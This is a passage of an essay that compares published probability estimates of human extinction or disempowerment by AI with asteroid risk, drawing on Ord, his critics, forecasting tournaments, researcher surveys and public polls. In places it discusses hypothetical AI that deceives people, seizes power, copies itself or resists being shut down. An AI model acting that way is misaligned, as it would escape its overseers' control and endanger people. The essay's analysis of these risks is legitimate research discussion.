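Ord's 1 in 10 includes outcomes in which people survive, so it is not an estimate of extinction. "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk," he told Wiblin and colleagues. He thought an AI that had gone badly wrong might well keep people alive, perhaps because they would be the most interesting thing within its reach. To get the risk of extinction, you have to multiply the 1 in 10 by the chance that an AI in control would kill everyone, which Ord doesn't give. If that chance were 10%, the risk of extinction would be 1 in 100.

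People still conflate human extinction with loss of control of AI. For example, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, but he sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

It is also unclear which AI disasters Ord's estimate covers. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, notes that Ord's book concentrates on an AI seizing power but also mentions people gradually handing over decisions to AI, and people deliberately misusing AI that does exactly what they want. If the 1 in 10 leaves out the last two, Ord's full estimate of the risk from AI is higher.

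Finally, the 1 in 10 figure, like LeCun's estimate, allows for people doing safety work. Ord expects near misses and obvious advances to make people take the danger more seriously. He puts the total existential risk this century, from all causes, at 1 in 6, but at about 1 in 3 if humanity carries on mostly ignoring it.

### Ord's warnings and revisions

In the book, Ord warns that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Rounding to the nearest power of ten could by itself produce an error of about that size, since the halfway point between two powers on a logarithmic scale is √10, or about 3.2. MichaelA found this margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject, and I think most readers would too. An estimate of 1 in 10 could also easily be a hundred times too high, though it can be at most ten times too low, because no probability exceeds 1.

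Ord said that someone who put the risk from AI at 2% rather than 10% would not be disagreeing with him very much, because it takes little evidence to change such an uncertain estimate by a factor of five. He also said that much the same actions would make sense at either figure.

Ord returned to his estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones so heavily and "none of them have moved that far". He thought some changes in AI had raised the risk and others had lowered it. The leading systems of 2019 were game-playing programs that learned to defeat an opponent and knew nothing about human values. Language models have read a vast amount of human writing, much of it about how people treat each other, so the problem now is getting them to care about ethics rather than telling them about it. They were also not agents by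 default, although he expected that people would be able to turn them into agents, and companies have since done so. He called the race between the largest technology companies a bad development and the new interest from governments a good one.

Ord's view of timing has become more definite. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) now puts his median date for AI capable of taking over the world at 2038, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a hundred. That range leaves at least a 10% chance that such AI takes more than a century to arrive, so the chance of it arriving within a century is at most 90%. Replacing the original 50% with 90% and keeping the 20% raises the estimate from 10% to 18%. This is only arithmetic on Ord's numbers, and he may well have changed his mind about the 20% too. But it shows that the estimate now depends almost entirely on the 20%,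 which is the less well supported of the two figures.

### Whether the two numbers belong on one scale

The best-known case against all such figures is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

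One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't work out from any of these how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a model of how the world works. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works for asteroids, because impacts are purely physical and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small ones to large ones. The risk from AI depends on inventions not yet made and on what governments and companies do, and there is no accepted model of either.

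That leaves personal judgment, backed by the forecaster's record on other questions. But a good record doesn't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Their forecasts differ only slightly, and only on the rarest events, so their scores are almost identical. If the minimum is ε, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows as 1/ε⁴ under one common scoring rule and 1/ε⁶ under another. For a minimum of 1%, that is about a hundred million forecasts under the first rule and a trillion under the second.

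If a forecaster puts the risk at 1% when it is really one in a million, the error could go undetected forever. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many forecasters overestimate the risk, because people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to go into AI, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, adds that nobody has properly defined the danger. Risk analysts multiply the probability of a hazard by how much is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is. The hazard is clear for an asteroid, but "AI" could mean almost anything, and so could "similarly bad outcomes".

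I find most of this convincing as a case against treating 1 in 10 as a measurement. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. Fodor's figure is 1 in 2,000, even though it counts more kinds of disaster. These estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand, while estimates of how often 10 km asteroids hit the Earth don't differ that much.

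But the claim that AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction is also a claim about probability, and it has no past cases or accepted model behind it either. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the essay, asking whether uncertainty doesn't apply in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they set this aside in a footnote because they think people who want governments to restrict AI must justify their numbers first. That may be a good rule for governments, but it doesn't help us judge which risk is bigger, since neither answer can be assumed by default.

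When the head of a US regulator called her 15% p(doom) optimistic, they remarked that it was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist. Taken literally, this means a techno-optimist would put the risk at no more than about 1 in 7,000, which is still roughly 150 times Ord's figure for asteroids.

### Does uncertainty make a risk small?

Ord disagrees with people who start from a tiny probability and wait for proof when the evidence for a danger is weak. He told Wiblin and colleagues that demanding proof may be useful in science, where it keeps out false discoveries, but that it is not how to estimate a probability. If many experts expect machines to overtake people, he sees no reason to start by assuming that people will stay in control. He would start somewhere between 5% and 95%. He also argues that uncertainty is often what makes something dangerous. For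 example, we can't rule out extinction from a nuclear winter because we don't know for certain how many people it would kill.

Koehler objected that, by this logic, we should most fear the dangers nobody has thought of, since we know least about them. Ord largely agreed. He said that ignorance alone wasn't enough, and that he would worry much less about AI without the specific arguments about intelligence and power and about why a machine might deceive people to reach its goals. His estimate therefore depends on those arguments, and a critic who can refute them has a good reason for a low estimate.

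Uncertainty can also be a reason to pay attention without settling on a number. The mathematician Timothy Gowers recently joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he says he is "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, goes further, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities for such events can still help policymakers. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she has some stake in the answer.

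### Attacks on the argument itself

Fodor does try to knock the arguments down. He breaks the risk into four steps. He gives even odds that AI able to outperform people at essentially everything arrives within a century. He then gives a 10% chance to each of three further steps: that it gains the power to dominate humanity, that it has a reason to, and that it either kills everyone or stays in control permanently. That makes

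0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000, about 200 times lower than Ord's estimate.

He argues that Hitler and Stalin were not the cleverest people of their time and did not build their power from nothing. They took over existing parties and states by winning loyalty and scheming, which a machine without a body might do badly. Ord's argument also seems to assume an AI that relentlessly maximises some reward, whereas people often settle for what is good enough. And an AI free to make its own decisions might change its goals later, so its rule need not be permanent.

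One commenter replied that an AI could deal with people through a screen, as everyone was doing during the pandemic, and that if power comes from something other than intelligence, future machines may be superhuman at that. This seems right to me, and progress over the last few years has weakened the case for Fodor's doubts about what deep learning could do. His point about motives has held up better. But even his estimate of 1 in 2,000 doesn't make AI a smaller risk than asteroids, since it is 500 times Ord's estimate for asteroids and five times Ord's total for all natural risk.

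The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related complaint in a blog series called *Exaggerating the Risks*. On AI, he questions the inference that because a machine would find some power useful, it would take enough to disempower humanity permanently. Bengio's argument in Toronto, that staying in existence helps with almost any goal, supports only the claim that some power would be useful. Thorstad is right that the further conclusion needs more argument than it usually gets, but finding flaws in the case for a high probability doesn't show that the probability is very low.

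*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by the American research institute RAND, examines the last step in the argument, how an AI could actually kill everyone. It considers nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate overheating of the planet, and finds that causing extinction would be extremely hard, though it could not rule it out. Even a full nuclear exchange would probably leave survivors. The AI would also need to have extinction as its goal, control important physical systems, get people to help it or fail to notice, and keep itself running once they were gone. For disease, Fodor points out that if about 7,000 people are enough to keep the species going, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity.

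This is a strong reason to think extinction is much less likely than existential catastrophe. It does little to lower Ord's own figure, since he never claimed that the AI would kill everyone. And people trying to list the ways a much more capable opponent could win will probably miss some.

### How confident LeCun's comparison has to be

Here is an illustration, with numbers chosen for simplicity. Suppose there is a 50% chance of superhuman AI this century, and a 10% chance that losing control of it means extinction. Call the chance of losing control x. The risk of extinction is then

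0.5 × x × 0.1 = 0.05x

For this to be below one in a million, x must be below 1 in 50,000. Anyone who accepts the other two numbers and still ranks AI below asteroids must be more than 99.998% sure that people will keep control of machines smarter than themselves.

The RAND study suggests one way to relax this limit on x. If losing control led to extinction only one time in a thousand, x could be as high as 1 in 500, which is still a very confident estimate for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

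Critics rightly answer that chains of guessed numbers can produce almost any estimate. If six things must all go wrong for disaster to happen, and each is given a 10% chance, the risk is one in a million. If six things must all go right to prevent disaster, and each is given a 90% chance, the risk is 47%. Both ways of dividing up the problem sound reasonable, and the estimate depends mostly on which one somebody chose.

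The commenter who answered Fodor, for example, put different numbers into the same four steps and got about 1%, then merged two of the steps to allow for many AI systems acting together and got about 8%. In the forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, an eleven-step chain gave 37.5%. The author thought this far too high and adjusted it to 3.38%, then a year later had moved to the figure in the title, changes so large that the decimal places mean little.

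The illustration shows what someone has to believe to reach a given answer, but it doesn't establish what the risk is. Anyone who gives an answer relies on beliefs like these, even if they refuse to write the numbers down.

Ord said that his estimate is the average of a broad range of possible values. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that such averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, because a few very high values pull the average up while most values are much lower. Bates's best estimate is 1.6%. One can consistently think that the danger is probably small and that the average is high.

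When you average over possible estimates, even a small chance that Ord is right can put the risk from AI well above the risk from asteroids. Suppose you give his 1 in 10 estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and otherwise put the risk at zero. Your overall estimate is then 1 in 10,000, a hundred times his figure for asteroids. To get below his asteroid figure of one in a million, you would have to give him less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right.

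Vasco Grilo argued against this kind of reasoning in the comments on *The Precipice Revisited*. He had estimated the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion a year, and another commenter objected that giving almost any weight to more pessimistic models would raise that estimate enormously. Grilo replied that a model deserves less weight if its predictions are wild. For example, nobody thinks a baby has a one in a million chance of growing tall enough to reach the Sun just because we haven't observed enough babies.

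The other commenter agreed about the baby, but said the confidence comes from knowing that muscles could not hold up such a body, there isn't enough food or air, and nobody lives long enough. With only a table of past heights to go on, the commenter would not have given million-to-one odds against someone reaching 242 cm. Astronomers also have physical reasons to be confident about the largest asteroids, because they can calculate the orbits, whereas LeCun's confidence about AI rests on a design that he says nobody has built.

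## What forecasters, AI researchers and the public say about both risks

### The 2022 tournament

The estimates so far come mostly from individuals, each with their own definitions. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The group included 89 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-term predictions), 32 experts on AI, and 48 experts on other threats to humanity (Mandel, 2023, *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*).

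The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. Neither definition covers a world in which billions of people survive under the control of machines, but Ord's 1 in 10 estimate includes that outcome.

Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explained the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, again in mixed teams, and once more after seeing other teams' work. Teammates voted on whose explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to reward the participants, so they also had to predict what the other experts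 and superforecasters would say, and the organisers rewarded accurate predictions.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians.

| Median probability of human extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI (AI experts) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| From AI (superforecasters) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| From natural causes (superforecasters) | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |

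Even the superforecasters, who were the sceptical group, put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, about 88 times their estimate for all natural causes combined. There was no separate question about asteroids, but 0.38% is about 3,800 times Ord's estimate for asteroids.

For the years up to 2030, though, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from natural causes four times higher than the risk from AI. Their estimates for natural causes grow roughly in proportion to the number of years, at about 1 in 2 million a year, as they should for a steady hazard. Their estimates for AI start lower and rise much faster. In 2022 someone could therefore have thought, without contradiction, that AI was less dangerous than nature for the rest of the decade and far more dangerous over the century.

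*How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), a blog post on the institute's results, also reports estimates for catastrophes short of extinction. Superforecasters put the chance of a natural catastrophe by 2100 at 0.05%, and experts put it at 0.09%. For an AI catastrophe, the figures are 2.13% and 12%. By these estimates, an AI catastrophe is about 43 times as likely as a natural one according to superforecasters, and about 133 times as likely according to experts. The second ratio is rough because the 12% comes from AI specialists and the 0.09% may come from other experts.

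These ratios leave out natural pandemics, which the organisers asked about separately. Superforecasters put the chance that a natural disease causes extinction at 0.0018%, so including it changes the extinction ratio little. But they put the chance that one kills a tenth of humanity at 1%, twenty times their figure for all other natural causes combined. With disease included, they rate AI as only about twice as likely as natural causes to produce a catastrophe on that scale.

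Estimates also varied enormously around the medians. Among superforecasters who gave an answer above zero, the highest estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. At least a tenth of all superforecasters put it below 1 in 5 million, which is lower than Ord's figure for asteroids. LeCun's ranking therefore has some support among people with good forecasting records, though most disagree with it.

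### What the two sides argued about

The most common argument for a low estimate was that killing everyone is very hard. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes with no outside contact, which is twice the threshold for extinction. The team argued that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would have no reason to hunt them down. Others replied that a very advanced AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of, or kill people as a side effect. One team gave the example of an AI that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

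The AI experts and superforecasters mostly disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. The difficulty of killing the last few thousand people explains only a little of the gap between their estimates. The AI experts' estimate was eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and still nearly six times for catastrophe, which doesn't require killing everyone. If the main disagreement were about killing the last survivors, the two groups should have been much closer on catastrophe.

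### How much the tournament figures are worth

Superforecasters and AI experts argued for four months, with money offered for persuading others, but few changed their minds. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views. Even the experts' fall may have had other causes, such as news during those months about growing interest in AI safety.

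Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in some debates an expert would cite Ord's book as the basis for a forecast, and a superforecaster would answer that this was one philosopher's opinion and no evidence at all. The superforecaster had a point, because if some experts took their numbers from Ord, the experts' median is not fully independent support for his estimate.

The experts were also an unusual group. According to the full report, as quoted in a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of them had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard extinction as one of the world's most important problems. Only 9% of the superforecasters had. According to another comment, about half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Selection may also have brought the two groups'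 forecasts closer together. Karger said that three superforecasters declined to take part because they didn't think the risks were real and would rather do crosswords, and that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend 50 hours forecasting them.

People who were better at predicting what others would say tended to give lower estimates. The median for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. Hadshar warns against giving this pattern much weight, because superforecasters are a small community who already know each other's opinions. Even 0.088% is still 20 times the superforecasters' median for natural extinction.

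Nobody has shown skill at forecasting this far ahead, but some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172. Both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts 24.6%. Both groups expected clean hydrogen and carbon capture to advance much faster than they did, so their low forecasts for AI didn't reflect a general distrust of technology.

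The data don't support the conclusion that the AI experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. The institute found no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-term risk, and someone who is wrong about how fast AI improves could still be right that it won't kill everyone.

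The mistake about speed still matters, because the superforecasters' low estimate partly depended on it. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 0.225% without that assumption and 1% with it. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. So anyone who shares the superforecasters' general outlook but now expects such AI by 2070 should probably start from about 1%, which is more than 200 times the superforecasters' figure for natural causes.

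### Sceptics and worriers, eight weeks later

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about the risk from AI, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it, and had them work through their differences over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

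Here the term meant either extinction or a collapse, lasting at least a million years, to fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy. As in the tournament, peaceful but permanent rule by machines would not count.

The worried group and the sceptics both expected powerful AI, putting the chance that it outperforms people in more than 95% of economically important areas by 2100 at around 90%, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, poor communication doesn't explain the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

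The two sides gave similar forecasts for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or a severe fall in human wellbeing. This covers much more than extinction, so it can't be compared with a natural extinction rate. But the forecasts suggest that many sceptics expect the danger to come later and do not dismiss it, and one sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

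The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would narrow their disagreement. The best one they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close the gap between them by only about one percentage point on average. The sceptics put the chance of a positive finding at about 1%, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. They distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see an AI do something dangerous.

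### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey of AI researchers was run in 2023 by the research project AI Impacts. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean was 14.4% because some respondents gave much higher answers. Because the question includes disempowerment, the answers are more comparable to Ord's 1 in 10 than to the tournament's 3%.

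AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that respondents got one of three versions of the question at random, one of them limited to the next hundred years. The median answer to each version was 5% or 10%, so the result doesn't depend on one particular phrasing. But all three versions asked for a percentage, and asking for a percentage affects the answers a great deal.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey with effective altruism and reports critics' complaint that speculation about the far future draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That is mainly an argument about priorities, and it could be right even if the 5% estimate is also right. The survey's age is a better reason for caution. The respondents answered before most of the progress that has since changed people's expectations, and they may answer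 quite differently now.

### Opinion polls

In a 2023 YouGov poll, 37% of Americans were concerned about an asteroid causing human extinction, and a larger share were concerned about AI. Other worries included infertility, alien invasion and an act of God. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) describes the public's worries as a mixture of the plausible and the less plausible, though 80,000 Hours said it had no idea how to assess the risk from an act of God.

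YouGov got the opposite ranking in 2023 when it asked how likely each threat was to end the human race. AI ranked seventh of nine threats, below asteroids, with 44% of respondents calling it somewhat or very likely. This may be because the question had no time limit. Another impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs is likely over hundreds of millions of years, so a person could sensibly think an asteroid is more likely to end humanity and still worry more about AI.

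Results also differ when people choose from a list of causes. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 for the single most likely cause of extinction, 42% picked nuclear war and only 4% picked AI. When YouGov let people pick up to three causes, about 17% picked AI in one round. Many people apparently see AI as a possible cause but not the main one.

In a British survey that had people answer in their own words, 9% named AI and 10% named natural disasters. "Natural disasters" covers floods and earthquakes as well as asteroids, so the survey doesn't show what people think about asteroids alone. *24 of the us public is now aware of ai xrisk* reports a similar survey of Americans, in which about a quarter counted as aware of the danger from AI. A commenter objected that asking for a top three is a poor test of awareness, since someone may know the argument about AI and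 think other dangers more likely, and that two people with the same top three could have very different ideas of how likely extinction is. The author replied that most people consider human extinction almost absurdly unlikely, and that few have other extinction worries to put ahead of AI.

When a poll asks for a probability, the median and the most common answer can be far apart, and a headline could use either. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* found that Americans gave a median of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, but the most common answer was about 1%. It recommends showing the whole spread of answers.

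People can also think extinction is likely without treating it as urgent. In a June 2026 poll, 27% of US voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as a top issue.

### Percentages and odds

In a survey of the public, the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked 912 college graduates to give the risks as percentages. The median answers were 5% for extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% from AI. Mandel noted that the 2% was close to the experts' figures and took this as a sign that the public and the experts agree.

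The organisers then asked the same people again in a different format. They showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than before. Ord's estimate of the risk from asteroids lies between the two AI medians, 20,000 times lower than the first and about 30 times higher than the second.

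It isn't obvious which answer is better. Comparisons can help people who rarely deal with tiny probabilities, and who may write 1% or 2% when they mean "hardly any chance". When Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, she guessed below 1 in a million, then changed it to 1 in 70,000 on hearing the figure for lightning. The actual figure is about 1 in 50,000. But comparisons can also influence the numbers people give. In a follow-up, the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number still on it, perhaps meaning only "very unlikely".

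As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees expected a smaller effect, because superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and the experts had already thought about the subject. A critic replied that the public's answers moved by a factor of 600,000, so a smaller effect could still be very large. If the superforecasters' estimate for AI fell by a factor of a thousand, it would be about 1 in 260,000, still roughly four times Ord's estimate for asteroids, although their estimates for natural risks might fall too. So the format could remove most of the gap between the two risks and still leave AI as the larger one.

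### The argument of September 2026

Most of these surveys attracted little notice outside the field, but a resignation post by Jacob Coxon of Anthropic had more than 110 million views when Axios reported on it. In the post, Coxon accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

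Hubinger's estimate is far higher than anything in the tournament, where the median AI expert in 2022 gave extinction from AI a 1.1% chance by 2050. It is at least nine times as high, for a much shorter period. It is also unusually clear about both the outcome and the time span. Other insiders have been vaguer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that anyone dies. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that if people lose control of superintelligence then "most people could die", which the tournament would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction.

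The post shows that some of the people responsible for making AI safe hold these views and will say so in public. Their views may not be typical of employees, because people who speak up during a controversy are likely to be more worried than those who keep quiet. Some observers suspected the post was marketing, as Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, but telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product would be unlikely to attract them.

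Axios suggests that people inside an AI lab may use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance of disaster for the next generation of aircraft. If Hubinger's number is shorthand, it could easily be ten or a hundred times too high. But it would have to be a million times too high to match Ord's estimate for asteroids over the same ten years, which is about 1 in 10 million.
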